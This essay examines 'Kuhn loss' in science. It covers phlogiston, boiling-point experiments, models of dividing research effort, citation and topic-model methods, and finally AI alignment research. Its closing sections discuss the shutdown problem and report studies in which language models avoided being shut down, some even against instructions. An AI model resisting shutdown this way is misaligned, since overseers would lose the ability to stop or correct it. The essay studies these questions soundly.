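Hasok Chang wants scientists to preserve old approaches as well as invent new ones. In his 2012 book *Is Water H₂O?*, he argued that chemists in the 1780s had no compelling reason to abandon phlogiston, because each side solved the problems it thought important. He also argued that a surviving phlogiston tradition would have sped up later discoveries. Nineteenth-century chemists might have understood chemical energy sooner and been quicker to study cathode rays and other phenomena involving electrons.

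Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, doubts that there was a single phlogiston system to preserve. Chang's proposed path from phlogiston to the electron depends on treating phlogiston as a weightless fluid, but leading phlogistonists such as Henry Cavendish and Richard Kirwan identified it with substances they could weigh. The Dutch scientist Martinus van Marum, the foremost expert on links between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

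Kusch also cites the historian Carleton Perrin's counts of French authors. Forty-five had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, and another 24 declared their support in the 1790s. Only 6, or 8 per cent of the total, went on resisting after 1789.

Kusch's main argument is about trust. No chemist could repeat every experiment, so most had to judge whose reports were reliable. In the German-speaking lands, the deciding question was whether mercury calx gives off oxygen when heated. In 1793 Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt heated fresh samples, some supplied by his opponents, before more than a dozen witnesses. Each time he collected oxygen weighing as much as the calx had lost. Within months the leading German phlogistonists had accepted his conclusion. Kusch thinks that chemists who followed the dispute from a distance then had overwhelmingly good reasons to side with Lavoisier.

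Chang replied in the same journal that Lavoisier's victory had been slow and incomplete, and he denied that the reasons for trusting Lavoisier's side were overwhelming. Kusch's argument about electrons is stronger than Chang's, since van Marum was the person most likely to have taken the route Chang describes. But Kusch's point about trust concerns what a chemist should have believed in 1795. Someone could believe Lavoisier and still be glad that a few colleagues were working on phlogiston. Those colleagues would at least have kept asking why metals are alike, even if their answer was wrong.

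Klein argues that chemists could easily shift from one system to the other. If so, a rival programme seems less necessary for preventing loss, because a later chemist could have taken up phlogiston again from books. That chemist would still have needed a reason to read them.

### Recovering facts about boiling water

Chang has also proposed a less demanding safeguard, which he calls complementary science. In *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, Chang (2020) agrees with Kuhn that specialists cannot question everything. They must take some results for granted to use them as tools, and they lack the resources to pursue every good question. He suggests that historians and philosophers take up what specialists leave aside, by recovering forgotten results and extending them with new experiments.

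Chang's own example is the boiling point of water, which he describes in *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007). A British thermometer from the 1750s has two boiling marks, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". Around 1770 the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc heated water slowly in a narrow-necked flask and saw it reach 103°C. He then spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and this water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100°C in metal but at 101.2°C in glass.

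Chang had never heard of these results as a physics student, so in 2004 and 2007 he tried the experiments himself in a chemistry department in London. The boiling temperature varied by more than 3°C between vessels and was lowest in metal. Slow heating raised it to 103 or 104°C. When he removed the dissolved air, using a quicker method than De Luc's, the water reached 108 or 109°C and then exploded.

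*Modern theories of boiling*, a supplement to Chang's article, explains much of this variation. Surface tension squeezes a bubble of vapour, and the extra pressure is greater for smaller bubbles:

extra pressure = 2γ/r,

where γ is the surface tension and r the bubble's radius. A bubble that starts in a pit ten thousandths of a millimetre in radius needs about 12 per cent more pressure than the atmosphere supplies, so the water has to reach about 103°C. Rough or water-repellent surfaces hold pockets of air from which larger bubbles can grow, and they let water boil at lower temperatures.

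This theory comes from engineers, who need to know how boiling water carries heat away from hot surfaces, for example in a nuclear reactor. *Modern theories of boiling* still lists two puzzles: how dissolved air makes boiling easier, and why water in some vessels boils slightly below 100°C. The main question had therefore moved to engineering, and Chang learned of the engineers' theory only midway through his experiments. He recovered something that physicists and chemists no longer taught, but that science as a whole had not lost.

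The example shows that one person with old journals and simple equipment can recover neglected knowledge without taking researchers away from the leading theory. But the method may not spread. In a 2014 review of Chang's book, the historian Michael Gordin wrote that, as far as he knew, Chang was "still the sole practitioner" of complementary science.

### How many people should work on the weaker method?

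In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher separated what each scientist should believe from how a community should divide its work. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem. If all ten use method A, they have a 0.50 chance of success. If two of them move to a less promising method, B, the chances are 0.48 for A and 0.10 for B. When the outcomes are independent, the chance that both methods fail is 0.52 × 0.90 = 0.468, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

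1 − 0.468 = 0.532.

The community does better by putting two researchers on method B, even though everyone agrees it is worse than method A. The ninth and tenth researchers would add only 2 percentage points to A's chance of success, so B is worth their time if it has at least a 4 per cent chance. But this result depends on the assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
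|---|---|
| All ten on A | 0.500 |
| Eight on A, two on B, independent outcomes | 0.532 |
| The same, but B can succeed only if A does | 0.480 |
| The same with independent outcomes, but A falls to 0.44 without the two | 0.496 |

The last row shows Kuhn's case, in which a method succeeds only if nearly everyone works on it. A rival is most useful when the leading method already has more people than it can use well and the two methods would fail for different reasons.

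Kitcher also asked why anyone would volunteer for B. A researcher who only wants to use the best method will choose A, but one who wants credit for the discovery may choose B. With ten equal competitors on A, each has a 0.05 chance of making the discovery. If a single person working on B would have a 0.06 chance, an ambitious researcher should switch. A second would probably not follow, because two people on B would have only a 0.05 chance each, while nine people on A, with a combined chance of 0.49, would each have slightly more. Ambition would then raise the community's chance to about 0.52, which is only part of the available gain.

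The model assumes that rival groups are trying to solve the same problem. In many Kuhn losses, the old theory's supporters cared about a question that the new theory's supporters did not. Because the model counts only successes on the shared problem, it may undervalue a rival programme that keeps working on that question.

### When sharing less helps

Kevin Zollman, an American philosopher, studied researchers who have to learn the odds, whereas those in Kitcher's model know them from the start. Zollman (2009) uses stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger that researchers will drop a correct hypothesis because of a misleading result. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients, but he had used a stain that does not show them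 well. Most researchers then dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

Zollman's computer model, adapted from two economists, works in rounds:

1. Each researcher starts with a personal estimate of how well each of two methods works.
2. Everyone tests the method that he or she thinks is better.
3. Researchers see their own results and those of the people they are linked to.
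4. They update their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and start again.

If everyone settles on the same method, nobody collects evidence about the alternative, so a mistake can become permanent. Zollman (2007) found that communities were sometimes more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results, although they took longer to reach the right answer.

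Suppose, for example, that three doctors each put the odds at 2 to 1 that a new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients rather than 40 per cent. The standard treatment cures 50 per cent, so each doctor will use the new one as long as their odds stay better than even. The new treatment does cure 60 per cent. Each cure multiplies a doctor's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. In the first round, the doctors treat ten patients each and cure three, five and six respectively.

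If the doctors share all their results, all three see 14 cures and 16 failures. Their odds fall to 2/1.5², or 0.89 to 1, and they all abandon the better treatment. If they see only their own results, the first doctor gives up, the second's odds stay at 2 to 1, and the third's rise to 4.5 to 1. The second and third carry on, and their later patients will probably show that the treatment works. The chance that all three give up after one round is about 10 per cent if they share and less than 0.5 per cent if they don't.

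In complete isolation, the first doctor would never find out about the mistake. In Zollman's models, researchers did well when they formed a ring and each heard from two neighbours. Unlucky results in one part of the ring spread slowly. Good evidence also spread slowly, but it eventually reached everyone.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tests how far this result extends by varying the model's settings. It finds that limited communication helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, few tests in each round and methods that are almost equally good. Otherwise, fully connected communities are about as reliable and reach agreement faster. With more data, for example, the three doctors would be much safer sharing their results. If each treated 100 patients a round, the chance that those results would mislead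 them all in the first round would be less than one in a thousand.

Experiments with people have also given mixed results. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups search for the best spot on a hidden landscape, and the better-connected groups did better. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd gave groups a task that required combining earlier discoveries, and partly connected groups produced more complex solutions than fully connected ones. Losing a line of work may matter more when later discoveries have to build on it.

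Diversity can also do harm by lasting too long. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever preserves alternatives can also delay agreement on a successful theory. In medicine, some patients would receive the worse treatment in the meantime. *The Mix Matters*, a recent preprint, discusses the opposite risk, that researchers who compromise with those they disagree with may reduce the diversity of approaches. Zollman (2025), in a survey of the subject, calls the relationship between networks and belief "quite complex" and finds only a few general lessons. These are too few to justify telling scientists to share less.

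### Funding, archives and teaching

Reserving funding for minority approaches is a better way to apply these models, because a funder can keep some people working on method B without hiding anyone's results. The empirical evidence for such funding is indirect. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared American biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives people long grants and tolerates early failure, with similar biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers, and also more that attracted little notice. Their grants let them take risks but did not require them to preserve an unpopular theory.

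Cold fusion offers a more direct test. Most physicists abandoned the idea soon after 1989, when two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar. From 2015 Google paid about 30 researchers to look again. In 2019 they reported that they had found no evidence of cold fusion but had developed useful instruments and methods. In 2025 a group led by one of them, Curtis Berlinguette, reported that loading palladium with deuterium by an electrochemical method raised the rate of a known fusion reaction by 15 per cent. Their device uses vastly more energy than it produces. The funding led to a proper test of a dropped question and a modest discovery, but the results did not vindicate the original claim.

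There is better evidence for archives. Chang found De Luc's results in print more than two centuries later. In 1971 the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou was trying to extract a malaria drug from sweet wormwood when she read a fourth-century recipe for soaking the plant and wringing out the juice. The recipe did not involve boiling, so she suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient. She switched to a low-temperature method, and the extract worked. These are successes that people noticed, and nobody knows how many useful results remain unread.

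Written records also leave out what the people who wrote them did not know they were doing. In the 2000s American engineers tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, which their predecessors had produced until 1989. Few records remained, and most of the experts had left. Even after the engineers had rebuilt the process, the product was sometimes faulty. They eventually found that the old material had depended on an impurity that the original makers had not known was important. A small team that had kept making the material would have helped more than an archive.

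Teaching students about abandoned problems takes little effort and might give them a reason to consult the archives, but the evidence that it works is weak. In 2000 Fouad Abd-El-Khalick and Norman Lederman reported that three university courses in the history of science had done little to change students' views of how science works. They did not test whether the students could recognize a neglected question, or whether any later worked on one. A better study would follow students who had learned about specific open problems, such as the role of dissolved air in boiling, and compare their later research with that of students who had not.

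## Finding abandoned and revived questions in publication records

Chang found neglected problems by reading old journals, but a modern field publishes far more than one person can read. Researchers therefore look for signs of neglect in publication data, mainly in citations between papers and the words that papers use. These data don't directly show which questions scientists were trying to answer.

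### Papers that wake up

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that scientists ignore for years and then cite heavily. Early studies chose a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of later citations, so their results depended on those choices. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure that needs neither, the beauty coefficient:

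B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m.

Here t is the paper's age in years, cₜ is the number of citations it receives at that age, and m is the age at which its yearly citations peak. The term ℓₜ is the number it would have received if its yearly citations had risen in a straight line from the first year to the peak, so ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀)t/m. The divisor is cₜ or 1, whichever is larger, to avoid dividing by zero.

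For a paper with 1, 0, 0, 2 and 10 citations in successive years, m is 4 and the line rises by 2.25 a year.

| Age t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations cₜ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Straight line ℓₜ | 1 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 7.75 | 10 |
| Gap ℓₜ − cₜ | 0 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 0 |
| Gap divided by max(1, cₜ) | 0 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 2.875 | 0 |

The last row adds up to B = 11.625. The paper "awakens" at age 3, when its citations are furthest below the line.

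For the same total, later citations do not always give a higher B, although Ke and colleagues write that they do. Moving the two citations from age 3 to age 1 raises B to 13.875. B also does not count citations after the peak, which is a worse problem for anyone looking for recovered questions. A paper with 10, 2, 0, 0 and 9 citations has the history one would expect if people pursued a question, dropped it and came back to it, but its B is 0 because it peaked in its first year. With 11 citations in the last year instead of 9, its B would be over 25.

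They calculated B for 384,649 physics papers and for 22,379,244 papers from across the natural and social sciences, all cited at least once. They found no natural gap in the values between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which uses cut-offs, estimates that only about one in a thousand papers with few or no early citations becomes a sleeping beauty. The two results are compatible if mild delays are common and extreme ones are rare. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that listing sleeping beauties still requires choosing a minimum B.

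The highest B, 11,600, belongs to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest values, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The chemists' question about metals also got its answer from another discipline, physics. But scientists can start citing an old paper without returning to its question. Several of the top papers describe methods, such as a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, that later scientists needed for new purposes.

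The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen is also near the top, with an awakening year of 1994. By then Bell's theorem was thirty years old and Aspect's group had tested it. The awakening year marks a surge in citations, which may come long after a few people have taken up the question again. Like a historian's list of recovered losses, a list of sleeping beauties leaves out everything that was never revived.

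### Topics that rise and fall

A topic model is a statistical program that groups words that tend to occur together. If "pronoun", "antecedent" and "coreference" often appear in the same papers, the program puts them in one group, called a topic, which a researcher can read and label. The model treats each paper as a mixture of topics and ignores word order.

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) applied this method to computational linguistics in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*. They took from Kuhn the idea that successive paradigms use different vocabularies, though they acknowledged that he had much larger changes in mind. They followed trends from 1978 to 2006 in about 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive. They first ran a model with 100 topics and kept the 36 they found relevant. They then chose seed words for 10 more topics and used all 46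 as the starting point for a second run. To measure a topic's strength in a given year, they averaged its share of each paper's words over that year's papers. If a year had two papers, one with 60 per cent of its words on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences) and the other with 10 per cent, parsing would have a strength of 35 per cent.

Work on probabilistic models grew from about 1988, and statistical parsing and translation also rose strongly. Six of the ten most typical papers from 1988 were about speech or came from people who had already published on speech recognition, so statistical methods probably entered the field from speech research. Work declined on representing meaning in logic, understanding stories, and inferring speakers' plans from what they say. Research on meaning as a whole fell steeply until about 2001 and then levelled off.

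The change in dialogue research comes closest to a dropped question. Papers about practical dialogue systems replaced some of the papers about speakers' plans. People still studied conversation between humans and computers, but fewer of them asked how a listener works out what a speaker is trying to do. The model could detect this change because the two kinds of paper use different words. It would have missed a change of question that kept the same vocabulary.

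A topic can also appear to decline because the collection of papers has changed. Speech recognition rose sharply in 1989 and fell after 1994, although researchers had not given up the subject. Hall and colleagues traced the rise and fall to a series of American government workshops held from 1989 to 1994. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. Biomedical papers seemed to cover a narrower range of topics over time largely because their format had become more standardized.

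### Do researchers forget older work?

Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, used about 71,500 papers from the same archive to study "citational amnesia", which they define as not citing enough relevant good work from the past. They measured the age of cited papers as a proxy, because only experts can judge what is relevant, good or enough. About 62 per cent of the cited papers had appeared in the previous five years, and about 17 per cent were more than ten years old. The share of citations going to papers at least ten years old reached about 30 per cent in 2014, then fell to about 17.5 per cent by 2021.

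Reference lists grew by about 42 per cent over the same seven years, so the number of older papers cited fell less than their share of references. If a typical paper had 20 references in 2014, about 6 were old. A typical 2021 paper would then have had about 28, including about 5 old ones.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields on the preprint server arXiv. The average age of citations in natural language processing (NLP) papers fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 6.15 in 2022, but it also fell in computer vision, machine learning and general AI. They concluded that the average citation age falls in any field that produces new knowledge quickly, and that NLP researchers are not unusually prone to forgetting older work.

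A fast-growing field can cite little old work without having forgotten it. If a field doubles in size every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, so only about 3 per cent of its papers are more than ten years old. Authors who chose their references at random from those papers would cite hardly any old work. The number of language papers on arXiv grew about 32-fold in roughly a decade, although some of that growth must have come from people who had previously published elsewhere.

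Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Citation Amnesia*, using samples from 20 fields between 1980 and 2023. Many fields had begun to cite old work less, and the average age of citations fell most in language technology, by 12.8 per cent from its 2015 peak. When they divided each field's average by the logarithm of its number of papers to allow for growth, the fall in language technology was still 10.4 per cent.

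This adjustment does not remove the effect of growth. If a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year and the average age of its citations stays at 10 years, the adjusted figure still falls by 25 per cent, from 10/3 to 10/4. Wahle and colleagues also report that in computer science between 2010 and 2020, citations tended to be younger when there were more papers, as Nguyen and Eger would expect. A better measure would compare old papers' share of citations with their share of all the papers available to cite.

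None of these studies can confirm Church's fear that students no longer learn the old objections to their methods, because whether someone cites a paper doesn't show whether they have read it.

### Extracting questions with language models

Word counts don't distinguish papers that try to answer a question from papers that only mention it in the introduction. Some recent methods use language models to separate the two. *From Papers to Panoramas* (2025) uses a model to extract the research question, approach and findings from each paper's title and abstract into separate fields. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), a model produced 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers, using each paper's contributions and the gaps in the work it cited. Questions obtained this way fit what the paper achieved, so the method will probably miss a harder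 question that the researchers began with and gave up.

*Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) extracts claims about what each paper contributes and groups similar ones. By 2025, statistical parsing, a rising topic in the 2008 study, had almost disappeared from EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. The share of papers contributing to parsing had fallen from 5.1 per cent in 2020 to 0.1 per cent. The number of papers also fell, from about 38 to a handful at most, so the conference's growth does not explain the decline. The figures do not show whether parsers had become good enough, language models had made them unnecessary, or the work had moved to other conferences.

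Three of the researchers checked 136 extracted claims, and each accepted more than 90 per cent. All 15 main trends also kept the same direction when the researchers used a different language model. Small topics are harder to follow. About 36 per cent of the claims did not fit into any group, rising to 42 per cent for 2025, and these ungrouped claims could easily include a question that only a few people had taken up again.

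Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, get closer to tracing open questions, although they find relevant sentences by word patterns and check them with a smaller language model. In their network of 32,559 papers, some links connect a paper that proposes future work to a later paper that carries it out. A proposal without such a link might be an abandoned question. However, they extended only 3,669 confirmed statements about future work to similar papers, producing 43,666 links, or about 12 per statement. People who checked a sample of all link types agreed with about 80 per cent of the labels. A link is a reason to read the later paper, but it does not prove that the paper answered the question.

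Simply asking a language model whether a question is still open is risky. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested this with 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of them to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Anyone relying on those answers would think people were already working on neglected questions. Combining the model's judgement with separate checks of the cited papers raised the figure from 8 to 95 per cent.

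*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) uses language models to score how strongly papers support rival explanations of superconductivity. It includes only the most-cited tenth of each year's papers, which is reasonable for a study of consensus but would leave out most work on an explanation that the field had neglected.

### Why a decline can mislead

Scientists stop discussing a problem when they have solved it. After Clairaut explained the motion of the Moon's orbit in 1749, astronomers no longer had to debate whether this motion required a change to Newton's law. The number of papers on that debate would fall whether astronomers had solved the problem or lost interest in it. To tell which happened, one has to check whether later papers use the answer.

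Scientists also stop citing results that everyone knows. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) looked for papers that mention a discovery by name without citing the work that introduced it. In the 343 physics topics they identified, these hidden citations were on average about as common as ordinary ones. They found 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, but they warn that figures for single papers are provisional. The more often physicists discussed a topic, the less likely they were to cite its founding papers, so a fall in citations can be a sign of success.

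Because scientific vocabulary changes, keyword searches can miss both later work on an old question and the origins of a modern idea. A search for "phlogiston" would find almost nothing in twentieth-century chemistry and would miss Drude's work on why metals are alike, a question phlogiston theory had tried to answer. A search for an idea's modern name can miss its origins because later scientists often supply the name. In 78.8 per cent of the founding papers that Meng and colleagues identified, the phrase now associated with the discovery does not appear in the title or abstract.

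A topic's share can fall while the amount of work on it grows. According to Nguyen and Eger, the share of citations in language papers that went to papers at least ten years old fell from 14 per cent to under 4 per cent. If the number of papers grew 32-fold and reference lists did not get shorter, the total number of such citations still rose about ninefold. The percentages may be too low, because the average citation age was 6.15 years. If only 4 per cent of citations went to old papers and the other cited papers averaged 4 years old, the old ones would have to average almost 60.

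### Testing a claim of abandonment

Counts can show where to look, but someone who knows the subject has to decide what the papers are about. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) likewise recommends using language models to support interpretation, not to replace it. A test of the claim that a field has abandoned a question could combine the two as follows:

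1. Write down the question, what would count as an answer, and when the field is supposed to have dropped it. Decide in advance how large a fall would support the claim.
2. Ask specialists for every name the question has had, including names used in neighbouring fields.
3. Collect papers from the same journals and conferences for every year, in the neighbouring fields as well. Use both a word search and a language model to flag papers that try to answer the question.
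4. Have at least two experts independently read a random sample of the flagged papers and another of the rest, without knowing which are which. They should separate papers that try to answer the question from those that use an accepted answer or only mention the subject.
5. Correct the yearly counts for the errors the experts find, and plot both the number of papers and their share.
6. Read reviews and textbooks from before and after the fall to find out why it happened, and ask people who doubt the claim to name papers that the search missed.

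The correction in step 5 can be large. Suppose that the search flags 20 of 1,000 papers and the experts confirm that 15 of them try to answer the question. The experts also read 100 of the other 980 at random and find 2 more that do. The best estimate is 15 + 0.02 × 980, or about 35 papers, more than twice the number confirmed. This estimate is rough, because 2 hits in a sample of 100 are compatible with anywhere from about 2 to 70 missed papers. Random reading cannot prove that nobody is working on a question, which is why the doubters' search in step 6 is needed.

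A question has not been abandoned if the corrected number of papers trying to answer it has held steady or grown, even if their share has collapsed. It has also not been abandoned if the field now routinely uses an accepted answer, because the question is then settled. If the question has moved to another field, at most the original field has abandoned it. If the question has dissolved, the field did abandon it, but without a loss.

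## What would show Kuhn loss in AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Much of the early work was theory about machines that nobody could build. Most of the work now consists of experiments on language models, and some researchers think the field neglected important questions when it changed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did much to start the theoretical work. MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations from 2013 and published a technical agenda in 2014. Agent foundations is the part of alignment research that studies idealized agents mathematically to clarify goals, reasoning and self-modification. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should judge mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more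 intelligent than itself. The AI systems of 2014 could not make long plans or rewrite themselves, so researchers had little to experiment on.

The language-model turn is the shift of alignment research from theory about idealized agents to experiments on trained language models. It began in the early 2020s, when language models started to follow instructions, write programs and sometimes mislead their users.

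MIRI put most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and in January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and communications. In August, Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reported that the institute had eliminated its agent-foundations team as part of the new strategy. Because MIRI gave up the team in favour of public persuasion, not experiments on language models, its decision is weak evidence that one way of doing research displaced another.

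### Was there a paradigm to lose?

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail, a small group that works on agent foundations, says in *Pre-paradigmatic* that researchers have no agreed concepts, theories and methods, but agree on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. Others doubt that the label explains much. A contributor to *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* says that most people who use it do not seem to have read Kuhn. *Disagreements about Alignment* questions whether the field's basic disagreements will eventually settle. In *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature*, Alex and Elizabeth say that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, which makes it unclear what a paradigm for it would be.

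If alignment research had no paradigm, the field's shift to language models was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Verronen raised the same objection about phlogiston, and Leahey about introspective psychology. But psychologists still dropped the study of mental images for half a century, and alignment researchers could also drop a question even without a revolution.

Agent-foundations researchers posed many more questions than they answered, so a Kuhn loss in alignment research is much more likely to be a dropped question than a lost answer. One answer they did produce is logical induction, a method that MIRI researchers published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It rests on a theorem, and nothing in the work on language models refutes it.

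### Six criteria

Someone who wanted to show that the language-model turn caused such a loss would need evidence on six points.

1. The question was well posed, or researchers had partly answered it. The evidence would be a statement precise enough for other people to work on, or results that they accepted.
2. Attention to the question fell in absolute terms. A smaller share is not enough, because experimental work has grown so quickly. This requires yearly counts of papers and people, checked by readers who know the subject.
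3. Researchers who study language models cannot state the question in their own terms, or can state it but set it aside. Their agendas, reviews and tests would show which.
4. The question's presuppositions hold for trained models. The evidence has to come from the models themselves, because a theorem about ideal agents does not show that a trained model is one.
5. Nobody is pursuing the question under another name or in another field. This requires a search of the places where it might have gone, including philosophy and other parts of computer science.
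6. The change of approach caused the decline. Grant records and interviews would have to rule out a shortage of money, and also the possibility that theorists stopped because they thought their own work was failing.

If the question's presuppositions are false for trained models, the question no longer arises. If theorists dropped it because they were making no progress with their proofs, the field may still have lost a good question, but a new approach did not cause the loss.

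### Agents that let people switch them off

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to design an agent that would not act on this reason. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted an agent that lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their control as it develops.

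One idea they examined was to compensate the agent for shutting down. Let N be the value it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button, S the value it expects if somebody does, and p the chance of a press. If the designers add a bonus of N − S for shutting down, the agent expects

p(S + N − S) + (1 − p)N = N.

Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by blocking or pressing the button. But it also gains nothing by repairing a broken button, so it does not meet the third demand. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

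The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a narrower version in 2024. His agent must shut down when someone presses the button, never try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved that an agent will try to control the button if it prefers one outcome to the other, meets several standard conditions of rational choice, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 3, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent expects 6.5 if it leaves the button alone and 9.3 if it reduces the chance of a press to 10 per cent, so it will reduce the chance if it can.

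Thornley's solution is an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter life. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind. The agents collected coins on a grid and could lengthen the game by reaching a button. The training rewarded them for choosing at random between short and long games, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The team measured randomness by −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the probability of each length. This is 1 for an even choice between two lengths and 0 for an agent that always picks the same one. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for both randomness and coin collection.

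Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields two, an ordinary agent always lengthens the game and collects two, while the trained agent averages 1.5. The gap has no limit, because the long game could contain any number of coins. He is right that the trained agent collects less, but this follows from the property Thornley wanted, because an agent that extends its life whenever it would gain by doing so has a motive to resist shutdown.

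This theoretical work continued after the field turned to language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, treats the problem as a game in which a person sends an AI system a set of preferences and a shutdown instruction, and the system can block or cause that instruction. Philosophers now do some of this work, so part of the question has moved into their field.

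Experimenters have meanwhile tested how language models respond to shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of them, but not in the third. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated it in all three models they tested. The tasks were harmless, so these results are weak evidence of what a model would do if much depended on the shutdown.

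Such tests check whether a model lets people turn it off, but not whether it would repair a broken safety measure or keep people in control while it changed itself. Experimenters could study the last two as well, for instance by having a model retrain a copy of itself and checking whether the copy still accepts shutdown. Language model researchers can therefore state most of the original question, including parts they have not yet tested.

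It is harder to say whether the theorems describe trained models. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down changes what a sensible agent believes. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −500. The plan is worth 4.9, so the agent prefers it to shutting down, which is worth 0. If an urgent request to shut down raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 5 per cent, the plan is worth −15.5 and the agent prefers to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to tamper with the button after such a request. Thornley assumes in the proof that the agent has no such reason.

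Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that models apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes.

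These objections show that the theorems need further assumptions to apply to language models, but not that those assumptions are false, because Thorstad's own examples depend on an agent that dreads disaster or respects people's wishes. Alignment researchers are trying to find out whether training reliably produces such agents.

### What a goal refers to when the agent's picture of the world changes

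Ontology identification was another problem on MIRI's agenda. An ontology here is the set of things an agent's model of the world contains. Suppose engineers tell an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern, treating atoms as basic. If the agent then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, its new model may contain nothing labelled "carbon atom". The agent then has to work out which arrangements of particles count as diamond.

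Diamond is an easy example because carbon atoms turn out to be atoms with six protons. Phlogiston is a harder one because an agent built in 1780 to collect it would have had no obvious goal after reading Lavoisier. The agent might follow Priestley and collect hydrogen, follow some modern writers and collect electrons, or conclude that there was nothing to collect. Kuhn asked whether words such as "mass" keep their meaning through a revolution, and ontology identification raises the same problem for a single agent that has to keep acting.

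Researchers had started to work out how an agent should carry its values over to a new model of the world. In 2011 Peter de Blanc proposed a method for agents whose models have a finite number of states. It matches each state in the new model with the old states that behave most like it, then takes a weighted average of their values. If a new state matches an old state worth 1 with a weight of 0.7 and an old state worth 0 with a weight of 0.3, its value is 0.7. The method gives each new state a definite value, but not necessarily the one the agent's designers would have chosen.

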